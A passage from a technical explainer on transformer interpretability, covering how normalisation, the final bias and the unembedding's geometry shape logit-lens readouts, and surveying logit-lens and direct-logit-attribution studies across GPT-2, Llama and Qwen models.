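This would seriously distort a readout from the middle of the model. Suppose a middle state points in exactly the same direction as the last one but is 4.3 times shorter, the growth factor reported for GPT-2 small. The final prediction is 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 as before. If we leave the last state's logits as they are and apply the same fixed divisor to the middle state, we get 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. The KL divergence between the two distributions would be well above zero despite the identical directions, so a plot of KL divergence against depth would partly reflect the lengths of the states. The logit lens avoids this by dividing each state by its own s(h_l).

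Leaving out the norm altogether distorts the readout more, because it also removes the gain. The gain weights each entry of the vector, so removing it can change even the ranking of the tokens.

Dividing by s(h_l) also has a cost. In the actual forward pass, the model divides the whole sum by s(h_L), so the part of the final logits that comes from h_l is

```
W' h_l / s(h_L)        instead of        W' h_l / s(h_l)
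```

The two expressions rank the tokens in the same order. But if the state grows 4.3 times longer between layer l and the end, the logit lens returns logits 4.3 times as large as those h_l contributes to the final logits. The lens therefore doesn't measure how much of the final prediction was already present at layer l. It can assign a token high probability at a middle layer even if h_l contributes only a small share of the final logits.

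In Figliolia and Millidge's design, the state's length sets the temperature of the prediction. The model tracks length separately from direction, and at the end multiplies the cosines between the state and the token vectors by that length. A longer path through the network can therefore produce a sharper prediction. Ordinary pre-norm models lose the length at the final norm, so they have to encode confidence in the state's direction, for example by aligning it more closely with one token's row of W_U.

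A trained model can work without these divisions if its developers adapt it. Baroni, Khara and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models up to the largest in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). In a model without a final norm, a readout should leave out the division too, because the length of h_L then affects the model's own prediction.

### The final bias

In GPT-2 the final norm has a bias b, so every prediction includes the term W_U b, which shifts each token's logit by an amount that depends on the token but not on the text. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) found in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* that this term favours common tokens.

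One study ran GPT-2 on 5,000 text sequences, averaged its predictions over all positions, and compared the average with the word frequencies in GPT-2's training data. It then removed b and repeated the comparison.

| GPT-2 version | KL divergence from word frequencies, with b | Without b | Perplexity with b | Without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
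| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

Removing the bias b made rare words more likely and common ones less likely. In GPT-2 small, the logits that b adds to the tokens had a rank correlation of 0.78 with token frequency. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained this model further on abstracts of machine learning papers, the bias shifted towards the word frequencies in the abstracts, with the correlation rising from 0.38 to 0.62.

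The effect is much weaker in the two larger models. Kobayashi and colleagues didn't explain why, and they left the gain and W_U for later work, so larger models may store word frequency elsewhere.

The logit lens applies the same final norm, including its bias b, at every depth. This adds W_U b to every readout, even for states that the model never combines with b directly. Suppose the bias adds 3 to the logit of "the" and nothing to "trumpet". For "trumpet" to rank above "the" in the readout of a middle state, its logit before the bias is added must be more than 3 higher. A common word at an early layer may therefore reflect the bias and very little of the state. In GPT-2 small, it makes sense to compute the readout without b as well. In GPT-2 XL the difference should usually be smaller, and in an RMSNorm model without biases the problem doesn't arise.

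### Normalising the sum itself

The original transformer of 2017 placed its norms differently. In a post-norm model, each block normalises the state after adding to it:

```
m_l     = norm(h_l + Attn(h_l))
h_{l+1} = norm(m_l + MLP(m_l))
```

Every state now has a standard length before the gain, so there is no growth and a readout has no differences in length to correct. But h_L is no longer the plain sum of the embedding and the updates. Each norm divides everything that earlier layers wrote, along with the new update. Write s_1, s_2, and so on up to s_n for the divisors of the model's n = 2L norms, and f_1 to f_n for the attention and MLP outputs in order. Leaving out gains, biases and the subtraction of the mean,

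```
h_L = (h_0 + f_1) / (s_1 s_2 ... s_n)  +  f_2 / (s_2 ... s_n)  +  ...  +  f_n / s_n
```

In a post-norm model, old terms are divided more times than new ones. Suppose the standard length is 1, and each update also has length 1 and is perpendicular to the state. Their sum has length √2, so normalising it divides the old content by √2. After ten updates, the embedding's component is 1/32 of the state's length. In a pre-norm model with the same updates, the embedding still has length 1 in a state of length 3.3, a share of about 0.30.

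In a post-norm model, each term also passes through the gain of every norm after it, and these gains rescale its entries repeatedly. The same vector therefore reaches W_U in a different form depending on whether an early or a late block wrote it. In a pre-norm model, it would reach W_U in the same form from either block, because both terms pass through only the final norm. This makes it easier for early states to use the coordinates that W_U decodes, but doesn't guarantee that they do.

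Pre-norm became the usual choice because it makes deep models easier to train. Its plain sum gives h_L a direct dependence on h_0 that no block can weaken, whereas in post-norm the derivative of h_L with respect to h_0 passes through every norm. Srivastava and Kanan trained narrow models with 48 to 512 layers. With a shared learning rate, post-norm training broke down at 192 layers and above, while pre-norm kept improving up to 256 layers and got worse at 512. They also tested Peri-Norm, which normalises the output of each attention layer and MLP before adding it to the stream. This limits the size of the updates but leaves the sum unnormalised, so the stream is still exactly a running sum, with the normalised outputs as its terms.

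### A linear pass for one input

The division by s(h) is one of the few steps that make a transformer nonlinear. If we run a model on one text, write down s(h) for every norm, and treat these numbers as constants, each norm becomes a linear function. We can treat the other nonlinear steps in the same way:

- In attention, hold the weights a_ts at their values for this text, which makes each head linear.
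- In a gated MLP, hold Swish(W_gate x) fixed. The remaining factor, W_up x, is linear. For an ungated GELU, write the function as z times a probability that depends on z, and hold the probability fixed.

Every operation is now a multiplication by a fixed matrix or an addition, so the whole pass is linear. If the model has no bias vectors, the final vector y at the last position is

```
y = sum over positions s of  J_s h_0(s)
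```

with one D × D matrix J_s per input token, where h_0(s) is the embedding at position s. Models with biases, such as GPT-2, would need an extra constant term.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) computed these matrices for models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, up to Qwen 3 14B. The method blocks the derivative from passing through the parts held fixed, then computes the Jacobian as usual. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error below 10^−13 in double-precision arithmetic. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the same embeddings gave a result far from that vector.

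Holding the gate of a gated MLP fixed gives a linear function that reproduces the output at one input, while the derivative predicts how the output responds to small changes. Suppose a gated MLP has a single input x, one neuron and all weights set to 1, with Swish replaced by the identity, so that its output is x × x. At x = 3 the output is 9. Holding the gate at 3 gives the linear function 3x, which also equals 9 at this input. The derivative here is 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 18 instead of 9. But if x rises to 3.01, the output rises by about 0.06, as the derivative predicts, while 3x rises by only 0.03.

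The tiny error in Golden's experiment is therefore a check of the algebra and the code, not evidence that language models are nearly linear. For any nonzero input vector and any output vector, infinitely many matrices map the input to the output. Even within the model's own formulas, one could hold W_up x fixed instead of the gate and get different matrices with the same output.

Golden states that the matrices hold only for the text they were computed from. Changing one word changes the attention weights, gates and divisors, and therefore the matrices. A simple ReLU network without normalisation is less restricted, because it is exactly linear across a whole region of inputs. In a few pilot trials, Golden reused matrices from one text on another. Mixing the matrices for "The Golden Gate" into a middle layer of Qwen 3 8B made it continue "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge.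 The matrices can therefore carry some content over to a new text, but the trial doesn't show that they predict what the unmodified model would do with that text.

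## How does the unembedding turn any vector into token probabilities?

Every readout ends with W_U and softmax, whichever layer the state comes from. Write x for the normalised state and w_v for the row of token v. We merge the gain of the final norm into W_U and leave out its bias, so x always has length sqrt(D). The logit of token v is

```
w_v · x = |w_v| sqrt(D) cos(angle between w_v and x)
```

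A token therefore gets a high logit if its row points in nearly the same direction as x, and a longer row makes that logit higher still.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by e^c, and this factor cancels when softmax divides by the sum. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. For any two tokens a and b, with the natural logarithm,

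```
log(p_a / p_b) = (w_a - w_b) · x
```

Adding the same vector to every row of W_U changes every logit by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities don't change.

### One region per token

Token a outranks token b when (w_a − w_b) · x is positive. The points where this product is zero form a flat boundary through the space, with a ahead on one side and b on the other. Token a ranks first in the region where it outranks all V − 1 other tokens. Apart from ties, these regions fill the whole space, so every vector has a top token.

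A token can also have no region where it ranks first. Ignoring normalisation, suppose D is 1 and the tokens A, B and C have the rows 2, 1 and 0. At x = 1 the logits are 2, 1 and 0, so A ranks first. At x = −1 they are −2, −1 and 0, so C ranks first. B never ranks first alone, because its row is the average of the other two, which makes its logit the average of theirs. The same holds in any dimension for a token whose row is a weighted average of other rows. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) cites Grivas and colleagues, who concluded that such tokens are possible in theory but rare in practice.

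### What chance produces

W_U and softmax accept any vector of D numbers (here 1,600), so even random noise gives a valid distribution over 50,257 tokens. Getting a distribution from an intermediate state therefore proves nothing about that state. The evidence has to come from which tokens rank high and by how much, compared with what chance alone would produce.

Suppose x points in a random direction and the 50,257 rows are independent random vectors of equal length r. The logits then behave almost exactly like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation r. A token chosen in advance would score at least 4.2 standard deviations above the mean only about once in 75,000 tries. But the highest of the 50,257 logits averages about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, so some token will always seem to stand out, even though x is random.

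On average, about 12 tokens score above 3.5 standard deviations and 68 score above 3, so nearly every score in a top-ten list computed from noise would look impressive on its own. A larger vocabulary raises the top score expected from noise only slightly, to about 4.6 standard deviations for the 248,320 rows of Qwen3.8 27B. For comparison, a state in the largest GPT-2 that pointed exactly along one token's row would give that token a score of sqrt(1,600) = 40 standard deviations.

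The top token's probability is less informative, because it depends on the length of the rows. With r = 1, the top token for a random direction gets about 0.08%, which is 40 times its share under a uniform distribution. With r = 3, it gets about 7%.

The rows of a trained W_U are not independent, which changes this baseline in several ways. The rows tend to have a component in common. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts that Mu and Viswanath found in 2018 that word vectors share a large mean component, along with a few dominant directions that reflect a word's frequency more than its meaning. The paper also compared six recent large models and found this unevenness about 60 times stronger in GPT-OSS-120B than in the runner-up. The mean component adds the same amount to every logit, so it does not change the probabilities that softmax produces.

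The frequency directions affect the token probabilities because tokens differ along them. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found that in LLaMA-2, a family of open-weight models from Meta, the direction to which W_U responds most strongly closely tracks token frequency. A random vector with a small component along such a direction raises the scores of all the common tokens together, or all the rare ones. Common words at the top of a readout are therefore weak evidence that the state encodes those words.

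Related tokens can also have similar rows. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that "I like" can continue with "cats" or "dogs", so training pulls the two rows closer together. Tokens with similar rows get similar logits from every vector, including a random one. If noise puts "dogs" at the top, "cats" may well come next, and the list will seem to have a theme. Such clusters also reduce the number of independent scores. If the vocabulary consisted of 5,000 tight groups, the best score would average about 3.7 instead of 4.2. Rows differ in length too, and tokens with long rows reach extreme logits more often. A fair baseline for a model therefore has to use that model's own W_U, applied for example to random vectors or to states from unrelated texts.

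### Room for more than D directions

The logit of "trumpet" is the dot product of its row of W_U with the whole state, so anything else in the state can change it. The 50,257 rows of W_U can't all be perpendicular to each other in 1,600 dimensions, but they can be nearly perpendicular.

In D dimensions, the squared cosines between a unit vector and D perpendicular axes sum to 1, so they average 1/D. The typical cosine between two random directions is therefore about 1/sqrt(D). For D = 1,600, this is 0.025, or an angle of about 88.6 degrees.

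If we accept slightly larger overlaps, the number of available directions becomes enormous. The chance that two random directions have a cosine outside the range from −c to c is at most 2 exp(−Dc²/2). N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs outside the range is below 1 as long as

```
N <= exp(D c^2 / 4)
```

and then at least one choice of N directions has no such pair. For D = 1,600 and c = 0.2, N can be about 8.9 million, with every angle between 78 and 102 degrees. For D = 5,120, the width of Qwen3.8 27B, the same c allows more than 10^22 directions.

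Liu and colleagues also use a known result that limits how small the overlaps can be. Among V vectors in D dimensions, where V is larger than D, at least one pair must have a cosine with an absolute value of sqrt((V − D) / (D(V − 1))) or more. For the largest GPT-2, this minimum is about 0.025, the same as the typical size of the cosine between random directions.

Liu and colleagues computed the cosines between all pairs of unembedding rows in models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families. The mean squared cosine fell roughly in proportion to 1/D as the models got wider, although the points were too scattered for them to fit a line. For random rows the mean equals 1/D, but a mean that is only proportional to 1/D could be larger, so real rows may still overlap more than random ones. In their toy network, which represents many features in a few dimensions, frequent features got long,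 nearly perpendicular vectors, while the vectors for rare features overlapped more. If token rows follow this pattern, a readout should confuse rare tokens with one another more easily than common ones.

The unembedding can read a token from a state that also holds much other content, because unrelated directions overlap only slightly. Suppose that every row has length 1 and that the state, before normalisation, contains a component of length 1 along the row for "trumpet". This component contributes 1 to the logit of "trumpet". If a block then adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, each token's logit typically changes by about 0.025, and the largest increase is only about 0.11.

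These disturbances add up, but some of the changes cancel, so the typical disturbance from k unrelated vectors is 0.025 × sqrt(k). At about 90 such vectors, the wrong token that gains the most rises by about 1 and ties with "trumpet". The state can therefore hold a lot of unrelated content without spoiling the readout, but the amount is limited unless the blocks write that content in directions that have little effect on the logits.

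### The softmax bottleneck

The model with rows 2, 1 and 0 also always puts the logit of B halfway between the logits of A and C, so p_B is always the square root of p_A × p_C. If A and C are equally likely, all three tokens get 1/3, so the model can't give A and C a probability of 1/2 each and B nothing. More dimensions loosen such constraints, but some always remain when the vocabulary is much larger than D.

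Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) generalized this in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. The model's logits for N contexts form a table with one row per context and one column per token. This table is the product of an N × D matrix of states and a D × V matrix of token vectors, so its rank is at most D, meaning that every row is a weighted sum of the same D rows. The model predicts the true probabilities in every context only if its table equals the table of true log-probabilities, apart from a constant added to each row, which softmax ignores. Adding these constants changes the rank by at most 1. If the true table has a rank above D + 1, the model must therefore get the probabilities wrong in at least one context, however powerful its blocks are.

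Nobody knows the true probabilities of language, so Yang and colleagues could only argue that the rank is high. Their indirect evidence comes from a model that computes several softmax distributions and averages the probabilities, which removes the limit on rank. On Penn Treebank, a standard benchmark, this lowered the perplexity of a recurrent network from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. The improvement fits the theory, but averaging could also help for other reasons. Models have since become much wider, but vocabularies have also grown. V is 31 times D in the largest GPT-2 and 48 times D in Qwen3.8 27B.

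Because of the bottleneck, there is usually no hidden state that produces an arbitrary token distribution exactly, so the Tuned Lens library inverts the unembedding only approximately. Given a target distribution p, it searches for the hidden state h whose distribution q(h) minimises KL(p || q(h)). If the model produced p, an exact solution exists, but it isn't unique because the final norm discards the state's length. Some directions are also hard to recover in practice because they barely affect the logits.

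### Directions that W_U hardly responds to

A singular value decomposition of W_U gives D perpendicular directions in the space of states, each with a singular value. Moving x a distance of 1 along one of these directions moves the vector of V logits a distance equal to that direction's singular value. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the singular values drop sharply to almost zero at around the 755th. They call the last dozen or so directions an effective null space. The shape of W_U doesn't force this drop, because a matrix with far more rows than columns can have a large singular value for every direction.

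Models make heavy use of such directions. According to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), they account for a substantial part of the residual stream's length. Cancedda had earlier looked for their purpose in LLaMA-2, calling signals in the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark". In roughly the first half of the 13-billion-parameter version's 40 blocks, removing signals that were dark for both the embedding and the unembedding did more harm than removing random directions, which suggests that the model uses these signals.

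Cancedda traced most of this harm to attention. Without a built-in attention sink like DeepSeek-V4's, a head with nothing useful to fetch needs a harmless position for its attention weight. LLaMA-2 uses the marker at the start of the text. An early MLP adds a very long and almost entirely dark vector at that position, and the vector stays in the stream until the last few blocks erase it. Cancedda tested this explanation by swapping the filtered parts of the states between texts. The swap leaves the first position unchanged because its state is the same for every text. Under this swap, the dark directions lost their special importance. That importance returned when Cancedda removed the dark signals from the first position alone.

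The logit lens would show almost nothing of this dark vector directly, although many heads depend on it. But if the vector is long, the final norm shrinks everything else in the state, which would flatten the distribution the lens shows.

The same effect lets a model control its confidence. Suppose a state yields logits of 2, 1 and 0, and the last block adds a vector of the same length as the state, perpendicular to it and in a direction where the unembedding has a singular value of zero. The state is now √2 times as long, so normalization reduces the logits to 1.41, 0.71 and 0. The probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14, and the tokens keep the same order.

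Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that work in this way in the last MLP of several models. These "entropy neurons" have unusually long output columns that point almost entirely into the effective null space. In GPT-2 small, the researchers set each of six entropy neurons to its average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed over 25,600 tokens, first normally and then with the divisor of the final norm held constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it removed much of the effect for the entropy neurons. They also found that entropy neurons lower the model's confidence when it continues a repeated passage, which limits the loss if the repetition breaks off.

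Baroni and colleagues checked this independently in their GPT-2 models without LayerNorm. Entropy neurons in these models still have the same long columns, but removing the three strongest hardly changes the loss, as expected if they act through the norm. Entropy neurons may influence more than confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), removing them changed whether a model relied on the prompt or on its stored knowledge more often than removing random neurons did.

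Weakly read directions also affect predictions in ways that don't depend on the norm. Xu tested ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, again using the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. Xu replaced each final state's component along these directions with its average over other texts, while holding the norm's divisor constant. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the predicted distribution several times as much on average. The top token changed in 25 to 48% of texts, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes.

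This is because a singular value weights every token equally, whereas a prediction usually depends on a few likely ones. In Xu's example, a sentence could continue with "cup" or "glass". Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.1 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.1 moves the vector of logits by only 0.14, but changes the difference between the two by 0.2. Changing all 50,257 logits by 0.05, some up and some down, moves the vector 80 times as far but changes that difference by at most 0.1. In Xu's models, the weakly read directions contained several times their proportional share of the difference between the unembedding rows of the two leading tokens. When Xu flattened the predictions with a high temperature, so that unlikely tokens counted for more, these directions mattered less than random ones.

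Xu's result is compatible with the earlier work because the directions differ in how strongly they affect W_U's output. The dozen in GPT-2 small have singular values near zero, while those in Xu's bottom 5% were still more than half the typical size. In Xu's experiment, a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss, and the median text showed almost none. Xu changed only the final state. These directions could have a quite different influence in a middle state, because later blocks can still amplify or erase what lies in them.

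## What appears when the unembedding is applied before the last layer?

The logit lens, W_U norm(h_l), gives the prediction the model would make if every later block added zero. It uses the model's own final norm and unembedding, so it needs no training.

### A small example

Consider a model with two blocks, three dimensions and a vocabulary of three tokens: "Paris", "Rome" and "the". W_U is the identity matrix, so each token's logit is one entry of the normalised state. The final norm is RMSNorm without a gain. After the text "The capital of France is", suppose the states at the last position are

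```
h_0 = (0.2, 0.2, 1.0)
h_1 = (1.2, 1.0, 1.0)
h_2 = (3.2, 0.5, 0.5)
```

The root mean square of the entries of h_0 is 0.6, so RMSNorm turns h_0 into (0.33, 0.33, 1.67), and softmax gives 0.17, 0.17 and 0.65. The same steps for the other two states complete the table:

| State | Paris | Rome | the | KL divergence of the readout from the final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.99 bits |
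| h_1 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 bits |
| h_2 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

The first block adds (1.0, 0.8, 0), which raises the scores of both cities. The second adds (2.0, −0.5, −0.5), which separates Paris from Rome. The top token changes abruptly, switching from "the" to "Paris" after the first block and staying there, while the probability of "Paris" rises more gradually, by 0.20 and then by 0.30.

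For a real model, researchers usually draw the readouts as a heatmap with one cell per layer and position. Each cell shows the most probable token and one number. *PatchLens* (2026) lists the options for this number as the token's probability, its rank or the entropy of the distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary.

### GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist applied the unembedding to the intermediate states of the largest GPT-2 on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. (For the plots, nostalgebraist normalised each state but left out the learned gain and bias.) Readouts from the first few layers were sometimes nonsense and sometimes shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. Later readouts moved towards the final prediction, often coming close to it long before the last layer.

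The early guesses were often wrong but sensible. After "GPT-3, an" they included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut" the lens returned "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", before changing to "oregressive". After "175" the readout changed from "million" to a comma, although the text continues with "billion". The readouts converge on the model's final prediction, whether or not it is right. By the middle layers, the final choice was often near the top even where it didn't rank first.

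GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so reading h_0 returns little except the input token. That token disappeared from the top of the readouts after a single block, although nostalgebraist had expected it to fade gradually as the next token emerged. At first this suggested that GPT-2 discards its input immediately. Two readers then proposed comparing each layer with the input as well as the output. The comparison with the input still showed a jump after the first block, but a much smaller one, and the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands. Its average rank in a random ordering of 50,257 tokens would be about 25,000, so some trace of the input probably remains, although common tokens such as commas may rank high just because they are frequent.

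nostalgebraist also tried a text that contains the words "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. The model must have kept "plasma" in some form, since it copied it. A likely explanation is that a head in a late block fetches the word from its first occurrence, so the state at the last position needn't contain it earlier.

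At its first occurrence, "plasma" kept an unusually high rank through the layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve surprising tokens so that later positions can copy them. But "G" and "PT" were preserved less well when they first appeared in the other passage. In another text, which repeated itself exactly, the lens showed the repetition only in the upper half of the network, even after several repeats.

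### Newer models

The 2023 blog post *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b* applied the unembedding at each of the 32 blocks of a Llama 2 model as it processed the text "The capital of Germany is". The first block gave "nt", presumably because "isn't" is common. Words for "city" in other languages had appeared by layer 11, and related English words followed at layer 14. "Berlin" appeared at layer 19, and its probability rose from under 1% to 96% between layers 20 and 24. It then fell as other continuations, such as "the" and "located", became more likely.

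The last layers had a similar effect in a reasoning task. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, generated 900 short stories about families. In a simple one, Michael has a son, John, whose sister is Elizabeth, and the story ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The model has to combine two to ten such relations and answer with one of 14 words, here "daughter". Curth and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families.

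In every model, the lens gave the 14 relation words a very high combined probability at around two-thirds of the depth, but it didn't necessarily rank the correct word first. In some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers to short stories began to appear several layers before correct answers to long ones. In most smaller models, correct answers began to appear at the same layer for all story lengths, and few answers were right.

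In the final layers, the combined probability of the relation words dipped in almost all models, and the entropy rose. The effect was largest in Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning. On the ten-step stories, its intermediate readouts were correct up to 50% of the time, but its final predictions were correct only 10% of the time because it often printed a fill-in-the-blank line instead. Curth and colleagues suspect that the prompt format is partly responsible, since later training had prepared this model for a different format.

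Training can change the depth at which the relation words become readable, even when the architecture stays the same. When Curth and colleagues trained all the parameters of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, the words became readable at much earlier layers, especially in the larger models. However, the models lost their general ability to continue text. Training only small additions to the attention matrices, a technique called LoRA, left the depth almost unchanged.

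*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) examines counting how often a letter occurs in a word, a task on which models fail. Most models tested were right about a third of the time, which is what guessing among 1, 2 and 3 would give. Yet linear classifiers trained on the hidden states at the end of the word recovered the correct count with over 80% accuracy at most layers, even for words absent from their training data. The classifiers were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. These classifiers learn their own directions, so they can find a count that W_U does not decode as a digit.

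Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of each model's wrong answer and the correct count. The final layer shifted probability toward the wrong answer by about 30 percentage points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 in Llama 3.2 3B, though the shift varied widely between samples. In the Qwen model, attention contributed about 9 points and the MLP 8, while in the Llama model almost all of the shift came from the MLP.

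Datta and colleagues interpret this as late layers suppressing a correct answer. But they averaged only over cases where the final answer was wrong, so the wrong digit must be more probable than the correct one by the last layer. If the lens assigns both digits little probability in early layers, the gap between them must grow in later layers, even if no layer suppresses the correct digit.

A separate experiment is better evidence of suppression. Datta and colleagues copied the output of a final-layer head in Qwen2.5-3B from one prompt into a run on an altered prompt. This moved the prediction away from the first prompt's correct answer. The effect was modest, 10 to 15% of the difference between the two runs.

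### Does the prediction form gradually or suddenly?

nostalgebraist described a smooth approach to the final distribution, but Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, argue that models choose their answers to multiple-choice questions abruptly. They gave four models 100 questions from each of four datasets, with options labelled A to D, and compared the four letters' logits under the lens at every layer. They define the hard decision layer as the one where the average rank of the letter that finally wins improves most. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, the lens ranked the correct letter first in these shares of cases:

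| Model | Hard decision layer | Before it | After it | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Any model has a layer with the largest improvement, so finding one proves little. The evidence is the size of the jump, which is striking for Qwen but leaves room for further improvement in the other three models. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the jumps were only 0.06 to 0.16. The layer with the largest jump stayed the same when Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal offered three or five answer options. It also stayed the same in nearly all cases when they trained the models further on the datasets.

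*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) also reports an abrupt change. It tracks a decision margin, which becomes positive once the readout favours the correct option. The margin crossed zero at layer 18 in Llama3-8B, 19 in Llama2-7B and 30 in Qwen3-4B. Removing only layers after this point could shrink the margin but did not change the choice. The crossing in Llama3-8B is at the same layer as the other study's hard decision layer for the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, but the crossing in Qwen3-4B is five layers later than in that study, so the exact layer may depend on the model version, the questions or the measure.

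Results on the same measure can also differ between models. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measured how often the lens's top three tokens included the model's final choice in two models that take speech as input. In Qwen2.5-Omni, this share reached 40% in the middle layers and climbed steadily from layer 21 towards 100%. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero until layer 19 and then rose sharply at layer 21.

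Averaging explains part of the disagreement. Suppose the prediction for each text switches from wrong to right at a single layer, and these layers are spread evenly between 20 and 40. Average accuracy then rises in a straight line over those layers, even though no single prediction forms gradually. Multiple-choice questions with a fixed prompt all need the same last step, producing a letter, so their predictions are more likely to switch at the same layer.

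The size of the jump also depends on the labels. On another dataset, Qwen's accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.70 at the hard decision layer with letters, but only from 0.27 to 0.57 with roman numerals. It ended at 0.72 with letters and 0.77 with roman numerals. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal also note that they tracked only the exact labels, so a state that favoured "b" or "second" would seem undecided. Accuracy near 25% therefore means that W_U doesn't yet rank the four labels usefully, but the state may already contain the answer in another form. In their brief test on open-ended maths problems, the change was less sharp, although Qwen's top token still tended to settle around layer 25.

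*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) splits the process into two stages, in which a model first collects the available options and then chooses among them. It uses a trained readout instead of the plain logit lens, and places the boundary at the first layer where the top-ranked tokens are exactly the options. This boundary worked well for GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama2-7B but not for Llama3-8B, where "neutral" stayed among the top candidates in a task whose only options were "positive" and "negative". In the family stories, the relation words as a group also became readable before the answers were reliably correct. The candidates can therefore narrow gradually before the model suddenly chooses between them.

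Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, give evidence that some of the abruptness comes from the readout itself. They used ordinary text and eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer they trained a map that corrects the hidden state before the unembedding. They then looked at which directions in the state each map depends on most, and found three phases:

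- In the first phase, which takes up about 20% of the depth, these directions gradually stabilise. The logit lens ranks the final token first about 1% of the time, but the trained readout already does so at 20 to 35% of positions.
- The second phase takes up about 59%, and the directions change little. The logit lens reaches only 3 to 10%, while the trained readout rises to about 56%.
- In the last 21%, the directions turn towards those that W_U decodes. The block outputs become up to ten times as long, and the logit lens rises to between 30 and 50%.

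Deeper models mainly have a longer second phase. The logit lens therefore shows a late jump where the trained readout shows steady progress. In these models, the jump seems to mark when the prediction takes a form that W_U can decode, rather than when the information appears. However, the trained readout may itself contribute to the predictions, and Lombardo and colleagues did not test their interpretation by intervening on the states. They also did not study multiple-choice questions, where models might still choose suddenly between the options.

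In generated text, the top token tends to settle late. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines a token's settling layer as the first layer from which the lens's top token stays the same until the end. In the models without experts, the layers above the average settling layer held only 7 to 24% of the parameters. The entropy of the readouts rose with depth and then fell, whereas in the family stories it fell in the decodable layers and rose again at the end. Neither pattern therefore describes how confidence develops in general.

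### Reading one component at a time

The logit lens reads everything written so far, but researchers often want to know how much a single head or MLP contributed to a token. Direct logit attribution answers this by splitting the final logit over the terms of the running sum. It records the divisor s(h_L) of the final norm on the actual forward pass and holds it fixed, as *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) explains. With the gain merged into W_U, and w'_v for the resulting row of token v, a component with output c contributes

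```
w'_v · c / s(h_L)
```

These contributions add up to the token's logit, apart from the constant that the final bias adds.

In the example with Paris and Rome, s(h_2) is 1.89, so the embedding contributes 0.11 to the logit of "Paris", the first block 0.53 and the second 1.06. The logit lens gives logits for "Paris" of 0.33, 1.12 and 1.69, which makes the first block seem to add 0.79 and the second only 0.57. The ranking of the two blocks is reversed because the lens uses a different divisor for each state.

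Breaking down the difference between two logits by block is often more useful than breaking down a single logit. The first block adds 0.53 to the logit for "Paris", but it also raises "Rome", so it contributes just 0.11 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome". The second block contributes 1.32.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used direct logit attribution to study prompts that forbid a model to say a particular word. Summed over the late layers, the contributions to the forbidden word's logit were:

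| Outcome | MLPs | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| The model avoids the word | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| The model says the word | +12.4 | −0.8 |

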